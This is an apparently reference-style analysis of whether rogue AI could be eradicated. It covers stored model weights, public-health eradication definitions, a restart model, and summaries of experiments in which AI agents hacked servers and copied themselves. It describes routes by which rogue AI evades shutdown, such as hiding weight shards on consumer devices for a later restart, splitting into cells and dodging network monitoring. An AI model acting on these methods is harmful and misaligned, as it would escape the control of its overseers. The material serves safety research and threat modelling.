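# Stored model weights and new model releases as obstacles to eradicating rogue AI

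## Stored weights, running systems and the meaning of eradication

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against the wishes of those responsible for it. If such systems spread across many computers, people might manage to shut them all down, but rogue AIs could still return. An AI model is a set of files that can remain on a disk, in a backup or on a file-sharing network long after the last running copy has stopped, and someone who has them can start the model again. Developers also keep releasing new models, any of which could give rise to new rogue systems.

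People disagree about whether a population of rogue AI could ever be eradicated, as smallpox was. Some think eradication becomes impossible once a dangerous model's files are in circulation. Others think old files matter little, because newer models and better defences soon make them harmless. A third view is that authorities could secure the copies they know of and delete the rest. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how long files survive and who would want to run them again, and partly about words, because "eradication" has a stricter meaning in public health than in ordinary speech.

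In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misuse, where people intentionally use AI to cause harm, from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that differ from what humans intended. A model that a criminal runs and directs is a case of misuse, and it becomes a rogue AI only if it also escapes the criminal's control. A person can still contribute to a rogue AI's return, for instance by restarting a copy and leaving it to run unsupervised.

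Work on emergency planning often uses a narrower category. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It uses a separate label, "nuisance rogue", for a system that resists shutdown but poses no serious containment challenge. Eradication means zero cases, large or small, so the broader definition fits the question here.

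### From a file to a running system

The weights of a model are the learned numbers that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training sets their values. Afterwards they sit in files, which a computer can copy exactly, so that the hundredth copy is as good as the first. Each number is a parameter, and the size of the files follows from a simple multiplication:

size of the files = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

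Developers often store each parameter in two bytes (16 bits). Rounding the numbers more coarsely, which is called quantisation, can reduce this to as little as half a byte (4 bits), but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Small models such as Qwen3.5-4B and its older relative Qwen3-8B would each fit on a cheap memory stick. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark for AI agents, lists Qwen3.5-4B among current open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. The "4B" in the name stands for roughly four billion parameters, which take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 2 gigabytes at half a byte each. Such labels are approximate; Qwen3-8B, for example, has 8.2 billion parameters according to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026).

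Kimi K3.1 Pro is near the other extreme. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put its weights online on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, as many as its predecessor Kimi K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) described in July as the largest open-weight release to that point. The Chinese technology site IT之家 puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, 2026). That is 700 times the size of the small Qwen model, but it still fits on a single large hard drive.

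Running a large model is much harder than storing it. The stored file does nothing until someone supplies processors with access to enough memory for the weights, and IT之家 notes that a single machine with a consumer graphics card has essentially no chance of running K3.1 Pro. The model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* names one compatible Dell platform, a server with NVIDIA B300 processors. K3 sends each piece of text to 16 of its 896 specialised blocks, so it uses only 104 billion of its parameters at each step. This reduces computation, but the rest of the weights must stay accessible because the next piece of text may need different blocks.

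The hardware needs inference software, which loads the weights and computes the model's outputs. This software is easy to get. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives one command to install vLLM, a widely used inference program, another to start the model on a server, and a third to send it a first message.

With hardware and inference software alone, a model can answer questions. To act over longer periods, it also needs scaffolding, which consists of the prompts, memory files, tools and code that turn a model into an agent. The weights stay fixed while a model runs, so the software has to feed the conversation back in at every turn. For K3, Moonshot AI tells developers to return the model's complete earlier messages, including its reasoning and tool calls. A restarted copy therefore has no record of what an earlier copy did unless someone has kept the memory files. The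 tools and code are easier to replace. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 with the company's own scaffolding and 67.3 with an unrelated program in its place.

Finally, a person or another program gives the first instruction. A stored copy, or dormant copy, is a set of weights that no computer is running. A running system is a set of weights that is loaded on hardware and acting, together with the software around it. In a restart, a person or a program turns a stored copy into a running system.

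Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical scenario in which a rogue AI arranges its own restart. Before it is shut down, the system splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When emergency measures appear to be easing, the program sends a prepared prompt and the model restarts across those devices. He grants that the computation and delays might be excessive. Larger models would also be harder to store this way. A two-gigabyte model would fit on one phone, but a 1.4-terabyte model cut into one-gigabyte pieces would need 1,400 devices for a single complete copy, and losing one device would make that copy unusable unless the system had stored spares.

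The models that are easiest to hide and restart therefore tend to be weaker, though the relation is loose. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial examinations, scores rose with parameter count across nine open-weight models (a correlation of 0.82), but one of the nine, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, beat several models about twice its size. Nine models on one knowledge-heavy test are also thin evidence.

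Stored weights can also change. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and *JFinBench* found it 3.5 points better with the same number of parameters. People can make smaller changes with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that alters how a base model behaves. Neither method requires the original training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. The missing recipe hinders people who want to rebuild a model from scratch, but not those who only want to restart it.

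A lineage is all the rogue systems that descend, by copying or modification, from one original rogue system. Re-emergence is the appearance of a new rogue lineage that arises independently of any earlier one.

### The ladder from control to extinction

Public health distinguishes precisely between suppressing a threat and ending it. In March 1997 the Dahlem Workshop, a meeting on the science of eradication, agreed on a graded series of goals. *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) sets out these goals with an example of each. The last column of the table below adds a counterpart for rogue AI.

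| Rung | Meaning for a disease | Dowdle's example | Counterpart for rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate efforts bring cases down to a locally acceptable level and must continue | Diarrhoeal diseases | Rogue systems still run, but defenders hold the damage to a level that society accepts |
| Elimination of disease | No cases of the disease in one area; efforts must continue | Neonatal tetanus | Rogue systems may run in a country but do no harm there |
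| Elimination of infection | No infections with the agent in one area; efforts to prevent its return must continue | Measles, poliomyelitis | No rogue system runs in a country or network; monitoring goes on |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently; efforts can stop | Smallpox | No rogue system runs anywhere or will run again; defenders can stand down |
| Extinction | The agent exists neither in nature nor in a laboratory | None | No stored copy of a rogue model remains |

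Smallpox is on the fourth rung, eradication. It has not reached the fifth, extinction, because laboratories kept the virus after the last human case, and no other disease has reached it either. By analogy, a surviving copy of a rogue model rules out extinction. It rules out eradication only if someone or something may restart it, because defenders then cannot safely stop their work. In disease control, such copies would be called a reservoir, a place where a threat persists and from which it can return to the population being protected.

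Gruetzemacher's framework corresponds to the lower levels in the Dahlem definitions. His first step, containment, targets the data centres, networks and power supplies that AI systems depend on. It counts as control, because he accepts that a rogue system may survive in a contained state. His second step, threat neutralisation, has to come before anyone lifts the emergency measures, since lifting them too early would restore roughly the original danger. The one method he describes as certain to work is leaving some or all of the containment in place indefinitely. This could never count as eradication under the Dahlem definitions, however well it worked, because the effort would never end.

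Even specialists have trouble with the middle levels. The CDC's *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, from a June 1998 meeting in Atlanta that included Dowdle, proposed dropping the word "elimination" and speaking of eradication within a region. Many languages use the same word for elimination and eradication, and officials had also stretched "elimination" by claiming to eliminate a disease "as a public health problem". The Carter Center, an American health charity, describes that usage as control to an arbitrarily defined level, such as fewer than one case of leprosy per 10,000 people. A government could make a similar claim about rogue AI while many rogue systems were still running.

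The older distinction is more useful for AI. Here, elimination means bringing new cases to zero in one region, with continued effort to keep them there, and eradication means bringing new cases to zero everywhere and for good. The Atlanta group's wording is still helpful in one respect, because it lets a region stop its control measures once there is no longer a risk of importing the disease. A country connected to the internet would find that condition very hard to meet while a rogue model's files remained available abroad.

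The strict definition refers to infection with a specific agent, so ending one rogue lineage would be comparable to eradicating smallpox. Ending rogue AI altogether would also mean preventing every future lineage. That is closer to preventing all new diseases, which no eradication campaign has attempted. The definition also requires the reduction to be permanent, which nobody can observe. Officials therefore have to judge whether the chance of a return is low enough to stop work, and for that they need some estimate of what is still to come.

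### A model of stocks and flows

The following model is this reference's own illustration. Its figures are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and they estimate nothing about the real world.

A simple model of rogue AI tracks two stocks, running systems and stored copies. Defenders remove running systems, but new ones appear in three ways: running systems copy themselves, people or programs restart stored copies, and new models give rise to new lineages. R is the mean number of new running systems that each running system creates by copying itself before defenders remove it. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the running population dies out unless restarted copies or new models replenish it. If R is above 1, the population tends to grow.

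Suppose defenders have just shut down the last running system and 1,000 stored copies remain. Each copy has a 1% chance per year of being restarted, and a restart leaves the file in place. Deletion, disk failure or seizure removes half of the remaining copies every two years. The expected rate is therefore 10 restarts a year at first (1,000 × 0.01) and halves every two years. A copy lasts about 2.9 years on average (2 / ln 2), so the 1,000 copies produce about 29 restarts in total (1,000 × 0.01 × 2.9).

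The number still to come halves every two years as well:

expected restarts after year t = 28.9 × 2^(−t/2)

This falls below 0.05 after a little more than 18 years. If restarts happen independently, the chance of at least one more is then about 5%. Officials might accept that risk or want a lower one.

After ten years, about 31 copies remain and restarts happen roughly once every three years, so most years pass without one. The expected number still to come is about 0.9, and the chance of at least one more is close to 60%, but officials who have seen none for two years could easily conclude that the campaign has succeeded. They could infer even less from a quiet period if restarts were not independent, for instance if the same trigger would restart many copies, as in Gruetzemacher's scenario.

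How much a restart matters depends on R. If R is 0.5, each restart leads to an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 running systems, including the restarted one. The 29 expected restarts would therefore lead to about 58 running systems over the whole period, in small outbreaks that end by themselves. If R is above 1, a single restart can start a growing population, though defenders may catch the first system before it copies itself. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.1, only about 18% of restarts start a growing population. But with 29 restarts expected, the chance that none of them does is below 1%. Experiments on whether AI systems can replicate themselves bear directly on R.

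An R below 1 may not be enough for eradication, because running systems can add to the stock of files. Suppose that R is 0.5 and that each running system also saves some copies before defenders remove it. Each saved copy leads to 0.029 later restarts on average. If a system saves more than about 17 copies, they add more than 0.5 successors on average, which brings its total above 1. The population could then persist through its files even though every visible outbreak dies out. Defenders who count only running systems would miss this until the next restarts.

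Of the remaining quantities, the survival of copies has the largest effect on the length of the wait.

| Half-life of copies | Yearly restart chance per copy | Expected restarts in all | Years until fewer than 0.05 are still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1% | 29 | 18 |
| 2 years | 0.1% | 2.9 | 12 |
| 10 years | 1% | 144 | 115 |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 14 | 82 |

Making restarts ten times rarer shortens the wait from 18 years to 12, while a half-life of ten years lengthens it to more than a century. Assuming a constant half-life may be too optimistic. If just ten of the thousand copies were in archives that never lost them, restarts would continue at one per decade indefinitely. The right figure depends on how long copies of model weights survive in practice, and on whether anyone who has tried to recall a released model has succeeded.

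The restart rate depends on who holds the copies, who would want to run one, and whether they have the hardware. Giving every copy a 1% chance of being restarted each year is a crude approximation of a world in which most holders would never restart a copy and a few would restart one immediately.

Age may also weaken the copies that survive. Obsolescence is the loss of a stored model's power to do harm as other models, defences and hardware advance, represented here as a fall in R. Suppose that R for a restarted copy drops below 1 after four years. About 22 of the 29 restarts would happen before then and could still start growing populations. The remaining seven could cause only short outbreaks, provided that the restarted systems saved few new copies. Whether and how quickly R falls depends on how fast defences improve relative to the hardware and scaffolding available to an old model.

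The inflow of new lineages changes the outcome most. If newly released models add one lineage every two years, these arrivals outnumber restarts from the original stock after about nine years, and they continue at the same rate after the last old file has gone. The chance of a full decade without a new lineage is less than 1%. There would still be long stretches with no rogue system running anywhere, particularly if R stayed well below 1, but defenders could never stop their efforts. On Dowdle's ladder, that is elimination extended to the whole world. Eradication therefore depends on how often new models give rise to rogue systems and whether developers can bring that rate close to zero.

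## The case that eradication is impossible once weights are out

Some researchers doubt that defenders could ever safely stop guarding against a dangerous model once its weights have left its developer's control, whether the developer published them, someone stole them or the model copied itself elsewhere. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the AI safety group Palisade Research, told The Guardian that the world is fast approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. His reason is that such a system could copy itself to thousands of computers.

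The argument starts with how hard it is to confirm that every copy of a set of weights is gone. Someone or something may restart a surviving copy, and the restarted system may then spread faster than defenders can remove it. If all of this holds, a period with no sign of rogue AI is very weak evidence that it has been eradicated, and the effort to eradicate it can never end.

### Copies that nobody can account for

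Barnett, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that deletion is hard to prove even for a model that has never leaked. His subject is how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He focuses on "catastrophically dangerous" models, which could cause large-scale harm themselves, help develop a model that could, or do either after someone modifies them.

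Developers make many copies of a large model's weights during training, because they spread the work over many chips and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at successive stages. Tamper-proof logs could record the copies a developer meant to make, but someone could still have extracted the weights from the hardware by other means. Barnett points out that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. A government could therefore delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

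Governments have less control over a model once its weights are published. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, but running it takes only a few. Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that nobody monitors, in which case stopping people from running a published copy could become "effectively impossible". If only a small group had received the weights, the authorities might be able to step in, though he thinks verifying that nobody had passed them on would be extremely difficult. He considers the release of such a model "almost impossible" to reverse.

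These are partly claims about what a government could know, since the last copy of a model might disappear without anyone being able to show it. That matters to officials deciding whether to stand down, but how much proof they need depends on their purpose. Barnett has in mind rival states that will hold back only if each is confident that the other is not cheating, and he accepts that his measures are less useful to governments that would settle for much lower assurance. Officials who would accept a 5% chance of another restart could stand down on weaker evidence than a treaty partner would demand. They would still need a rough idea of how many copies remain, which is hard to get for privately held files.

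Barnett recommends not training such models at all. Once one exists, he thinks governments would have to monitor the computers that could run it, including small clusters. Such monitoring, like indefinite containment, would be elimination rather than eradication.

### What happens when containment ends

Gruetzemacher sees a similar difficulty at the end of an emergency. He writes that lifting containment too early "essentially resets the clock", partly because of dormant clones. He also expects rogue systems to restart by default as containment eases, even if they made no preparations, presumably because the machines that ran them would come back online with the same files and software. Some systems might also have kept running in confinement, where they could try to deceive or persuade the people in charge. A system that stayed silent could be just as hard to deal with, because officials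 would be under great pressure to restore services and might take its silence as a sign of success.

His closest scenario to a rogue population is a swarm of modestly capable agents running on cloud services and consumer devices. The swarm is hard to eradicate because it is widely spread, copies itself and adapts to avoid removal. Shutting down particular data centres would do little to stop agents that run on equipment the authorities do not control.

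Gruetzemacher discusses two proposals from Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, for combating rogue AI systems directly. One is a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down and destroy them. The other is a kind of digital vermin that would compete with them for computing resources. Both are hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher notes that the hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the AI it hunted. A defender who released one would have a second powerful system to worry about.

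Replacing the network and computing infrastructure would be much more reliable. Gruetzemacher thinks it would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had approached an existential scale. Replacement would remove any files a rogue system had hidden on the old machines, as long as nobody else had kept copies. But if thousands of people had downloaded the same weights, any of them could copy the weights from an old disk to a new computer.

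Gruetzemacher therefore supports a weaker claim than impossibility. He places neutralisation, despite its difficulties, among the scenarios where regaining control is extremely costly rather than impossible. Much of his framework is about preparing infrastructure so that regaining control becomes impossible in fewer scenarios.

### Experiments on self-replication

A single restart matters much more if the restarted system can spread. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), who work with Ladish at Palisade, recount this history in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* and add that AI companies have since given the threat less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication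 from the capabilities that trigger one of its higher levels of safeguards, and OpenAI no longer treats it as a reason to hold back a release.

The Palisade researchers told an agent to break into a vulnerable web server and install a working copy of a model and its scaffolding there. In earlier work, a 32-billion-parameter model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to a second machine. The new test added the break-in, and a run counted as a success only if the installed copy answered requests.

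| Model running the agent | Working copies | Runs without a refusal | All runs | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 36 | 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 36 | 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 48 | 59 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 47 | 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 31 | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 25 | 26 | 0% |

The Qwen models are open-weight and copied their own weights. Claude and GPT cannot access theirs, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. Refusals make a large difference to some results, but they may offer little protection, because people can remove a model's safety training by training it further. Success rates also rose quickly between generations. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had a success rate of 6%.

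In some runs, the new copies attacked more servers. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, copies had spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. The researchers then ended the test.

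Most of the successful agents copied the weights directly from one machine to another. A few downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, although nobody had suggested it. A public copy can therefore help running systems multiply, as well as let people restart the AI. Taking it down would prevent those downloads but not direct copying between machines.

The test servers were easy targets because each had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and the instruction named the server to attack. Futurism reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that transferring such large files would give an attacker away. Air and colleagues accept that real servers would be harder to attack, and they think the main bottleneck would be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs.

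In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how a worm, malware that copies itself from one computer to another, spread through a whole network. Older worms such as WannaCry used a fixed set of software flaws, and patching those flaws was enough to interrupt them. The new worm runs on an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. It works out a separate attack for each machine and could exploit even flaws that became public after the model's training, so no single patch would stop it.

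The researchers built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and household-type devices. In each of 15 runs, they started one agent and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. Individual break-in attempts succeeded only 44% of the time, but other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

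The figure of 20.4 counts copies of the agent software. All of them sent their queries to a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied, because they lacked the hardware to give each network its own. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine with a GPU in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Every machine in the main experiment had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran antivirus or intrusion-detection software. The researchers also gave the agent special tools for installing itself. They withheld features that would have helped it hide, but this is unlikely to have held it back, since nobody was looking for it.

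Both groups relied on GPUs, which most household devices lack. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic suggest in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models may be months away from replicating on much cheaper hardware, in devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. They bought 15 TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them by hand. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the boxes cost $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

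Even a very large population on such hardware would have little computing power. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, an AI swarm of that size would have only as much computing power as 40 specialised AI chips. Eradication would still have failed, but defenders might reasonably worry less about such a swarm than about one captured data centre.

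The TV boxes showed that a model could run on such devices, and a separate experiment tested whether a model could be spread to other machines. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, installed a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all eight test machines in four of five trials, and on seven in the fifth. GLM-5.2 did not copy itself because it is far too big for a TV box, and it ran on a separate server instead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). That article is openly hostile to Anthropic, but it quotes the company's caveat that the result was an "upper bound on real-world success" because the researchers had left network ports unlocked.

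Switching off the GLM-5.2 server would presumably have stopped the spread, so the experiment still had the central off switch that Zhou and Freeman expect a real replicator to lack. A replicator without one would need a model that can manage the whole process and is small enough to run on the captured devices. Models of up to 30 billion parameters can already complete many of the steps, but they make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, though Freeman was less guarded on X, writing "whatever we do, they're coming!"

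The researchers also had each copy pass notes to its successors about what had worked and what had failed. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Someone who restarted an old copy without those notes would get first-generation performance.

### From spreading to staying

R, the mean number of successors per running system, depends on how fast systems copy themselves and how long they last. The experiments provide evidence on copying, under easy conditions. None had defenders who removed anything, so none measured R. The final count in Guan and colleagues' network does not give R either. The average run ended with 20.4 successors and 21.4 systems including the first, or 0.95 successors per system. But any population that grows from one system and then stops will give a figure just below 1, however fast it grew at first.

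A rough calculation shows how much the speed of removal matters. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days. For removal, *Anthropic предупреждает* gives the example of Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices. Internet providers can isolate infected networks, and the article reports a 92% clean-up of Mirai in 14 days. If defenders removed AI systems at the same steady rate, each system would last 5.5 days on average (14 / ln 12.5), and R would be:

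R = ln 2 × 5.5 / doubling time in days ≈ 3.8 / doubling time in days

The doubling time here is how long the population would take to double if nobody interfered. If that is two days, R is about 1.9 and the population grows despite the clean-up, but if it is a week, R is about 0.55 and the population dies out. A forecast of "days" is consistent with either outcome. Mirai could not invent new methods, whereas the Anthropic researchers expect AI-driven networks to adapt to defences, so removal might well be slower than it was for Mirai. But secure passwords and other protections on new devices would also slow copying.

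For the GPU-based systems that Air and colleagues tested, the supply of targets may matter more than the speed of removal. At a 6% success rate, a system needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. If each attempt took an hour, they would take less than a day in total, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. R could then be far above 1, but only if the system kept finding GPU servers as poorly protected as those in the test, and nobody has measured how many of those there are.

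If R did turn out to be above 1 against real defenders, however, running systems could sustain the population by themselves, and stored copies would matter much less. Stored copies become decisive when defenders have shut down every running system and want to know whether one will come back. The replication experiments do not show whether that would happen, because researchers started the first system in all of them and did not measure how often people or programs restart stored copies.

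Air and colleagues say they tested whether models can replicate, not whether they would try to. They report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although other researchers have provoked models into trying to copy their weights elsewhere. A person could also restart a model deliberately. This is the strongest part of the case for impossibility, because if thousands of people hold a copy, only one of them has to do it. Neither Barnett nor Gruetzemacher estimates how many holders would want to, but the cost would stop few of them, since renting the single processor that ran Qwen3.6-27B costs one or two dollars an hour.

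## The case that stored copies matter little

On the opposing view, copies of a dangerous model may survive for decades and still do little harm. A file on a disk does nothing until someone restarts the model. The model then has to obtain hardware and keep it while people hunt for it, and companies and governments will meanwhile be running newer models.

Many of the arguments come from a 2024 online debate among AI safety researchers about "autonomous replication and adaptation", an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adjust to attempts to stop it. The debate opened with a warning that the escape of such a system could be a point of no return, because people could relaunch it from the original weights, already on file-sharing networks, even after the large cloud providers had rebooted all their machines.

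The main sceptical reply was that a relaunched rogue system would operate at the fringes of society under constant pursuit. To stay relevant, it would have to improve itself as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less computing power. The sceptics made an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which might manage all of this.

### Paying for hardware while being hunted

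A restarted system needs processors for every hour it acts, and the models that are cheap to keep running are mostly the weaker ones. If a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory rents for $1.50 an hour, a small model that fits on one would cost about $13,000 a year to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.4 terabytes, would need at least 18 processors, at about $237,000 a year.

A rogue AI would also struggle to earn enough to keep running. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 essay, argues that any firm could start a new AI worker for less than a lone AI needs to cover its running costs. Crime would not help either, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would fill criminal markets with their own models.

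If AI work sells for more than the processors cost, firms rent more processors and offer more of it, until the gap has nearly closed. Suppose, using invented prices, that a system earns $1.60 an hour and pays $1.50 in rent. At ten cents an hour, it would take 15 days to save the first day's rent for a second copy ($36), so each system would have to survive for more than 15 days on average to push R above 1. A small extra cost of hiding could then decide the outcome. If false identities and middlemen add another 20 cents an hour, the system loses money and eventually has to stop.

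The argument fails if the system does not need to earn enough to cover its computing costs. A person who restarts a small model might pay for it, since a determined hobbyist could afford $13,000 a year. Or the system might steal computing power, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues was designed to do. Sceptics answer that the owners of valuable processors watch them closely and would wipe a captured data centre, leaving the system with neglected home computers and cheap household devices, which can run only small models. This seems right about data centres, but a rogue population running on neglected machines would still have to be eradicated.

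Participants in the 2024 debate also disagreed about how well the authorities could stop a rogue AI from renting or buying processors. One side expected any operation that spent millions of dollars on computing to attract attention, as large criminal organisations do. The other side pointed to the many untracked gaming and data-centre processors. A rogue system could recruit people to buy them in shops or set up fake start-ups to order them. It could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells, so that a raid on one would not expose the others. One participant had just rented three servers, each with eight high-end processors, without any identity check.

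Gedeon, who also took part, thought that identity checks at all cloud providers were feasible and would greatly slow a rogue system's first steps. Gedeon could imagine the system then stagnating permanently, but still expected it to be extremely hard to shut down.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The participant who described the separate cells claimed only that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, and he did not expect them to rival a well-resourced company. The sceptics were mainly arguing about how much damage such systems could do. A few hundred struggling systems might do little damage, but rogue AI would not be eradicated while they survived.

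### Competition with newer models

The sceptics' claim about self-improvement applies even more strongly to stored copies than to systems that have kept running. A copy restarted after five years has not improved in that time, and catching up by training would take far more computing power than running the model does. The system could instead download a newer open-weight model and switch to it, but then its ability to do harm would come from the newer release, with the old file only having started the process.

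Sceptics add that newer models would be a bigger worry. While a rogue system was trying to survive, people would be deploying millions of other AI systems, some for sensitive work such as AI research. If those systems had goals their developers did not intend, they could do more damage from inside important institutions than the rogue system could from outside. One sceptic compared worrying about the rogue system to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to build something far more destructive.

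That comparison helps set priorities between the dangers, but it leaves open whether the smaller one would go away. A rogue system can survive without keeping up with the leading laboratories if it finds enough machines whose owners have fallen behind on security, and a worm can specialise in finding them. How quickly old models lose the ability to survive this way depends on the slowest defenders as much as on the best models.

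Another reply in the 2024 debate was that rogue systems might undermine a deliberate slowdown of AI. If governments held back the leading laboratories, rogue systems might continue to improve, which would put pressure on everyone else to resume. Authorities can trace AI projects run by people through their employees, but a mostly autonomous system would not need any. One participant guessed that quite powerful AI systems at large could make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. The sceptics answered that a world able to pause AI development could easily throttle rogue systems too, and that those systems would be easier to detect the more work they did.

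"Easily" is doubtful here, because a model running on scattered graphics cards is harder to find than a leading laboratory with thousands of staff and enormous data centres. The debate also did not address how a slowdown would affect stored copies. Old models fall behind partly because new ones keep arriving and defenders use them. If new releases stopped, defenders could still patch their systems, but a stored model would remain close to the state of the art for longer.

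### Why replication moved down the list

METR now gives rogue replication less weight than it did in 2024. Joel Becker, who works there, told the podcast Latent Space that METR had "deprioritized" it relative to AI speeding up AI research. He added that threat modelling was not his speciality.

METR may have lowered the priority of rogue replication because it is a narrower threat than accelerated AI research. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defined the research threat as AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise sets off rapid growth in capabilities. This could cause or amplify many different risks, presumably including replication by more capable systems. METR still named rogue replication as one of its two key threat models, so it had not dismissed the danger.

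According to a participant in the 2024 debate, researchers introduced replication tests mainly as a benchmark, because replication was concrete, easier to measure than other dangers and roughly correlated with them. He said that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, regretted how much people had come to treat replication as a threat in its own right, though this account is second-hand. Another participant defended the benchmark as a reasonable way to estimate an upper limit on how dangerous a model could be, arguing that a model that cannot sustain itself is unlikely to do much direct harm alone.

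Anthropic made a similar change in its safety policy of October 2024, replacing its replication threshold with a "checkpoint". According to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company regarded the checkpoint's level of autonomy as a step towards automated AI research and other capabilities, such as replication. A critic quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company had not explained the change and had committed only to looking more closely. This criticism is a little harsh, because Anthropic also aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

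These decisions support the sceptics less than they may appear to. An evaluator with limited staff has good reason to study the automation of AI research first, whatever happens to stored copies. The decisions concern what the next models might be able to do, and METR and Anthropic could rank the threats in this order even if they expected stored copies to cause trouble for decades.

### The noise of copying 100 gigabytes

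Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly argues that an attacker would have to send around 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine it hacked. He told The Guardian that for a skilled adversary this would be like swinging a ball and chain in a china shop, as Futurism reports. He thinks even a medium level of monitoring would make Palisade's results look much less frightening.

A model with 50 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 100 gigabytes. Sending one copy over a connection of one gigabit per second would take at least 13 minutes, and twenty copies would total two terabytes. Many companies would notice that much outgoing data, particularly from a machine that normally sends very little.

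Smaller models weaken the objection considerably. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that copied themselves in Palisade's test, takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and about 14 at half a byte. A 2-gigabyte model would be hard to tell from a software update by size alone. It would also be a much less capable attacker, so a rogue system has to give up some capability to make its copies harder to detect.

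An agent can also get around the problem by downloading the weights from a public site, as a few of Palisade's agents did unprompted. In a company whose staff work with AI models, a large download from Hugging Face would look ordinary. The download still brings the same number of gigabytes into the network, though, and a hospital with no AI developers could block the site. Many home networks have nobody monitoring them.

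O'Reilly's objection is therefore good evidence that R would be lower in well-monitored networks than in the experiments. It has less bearing on restarts, because a person who already has the files can load them without sending anything across a network. Network monitoring could detect the restarted system only once it began to act or spread.

### Few restarts, fast ageing and strong defenders

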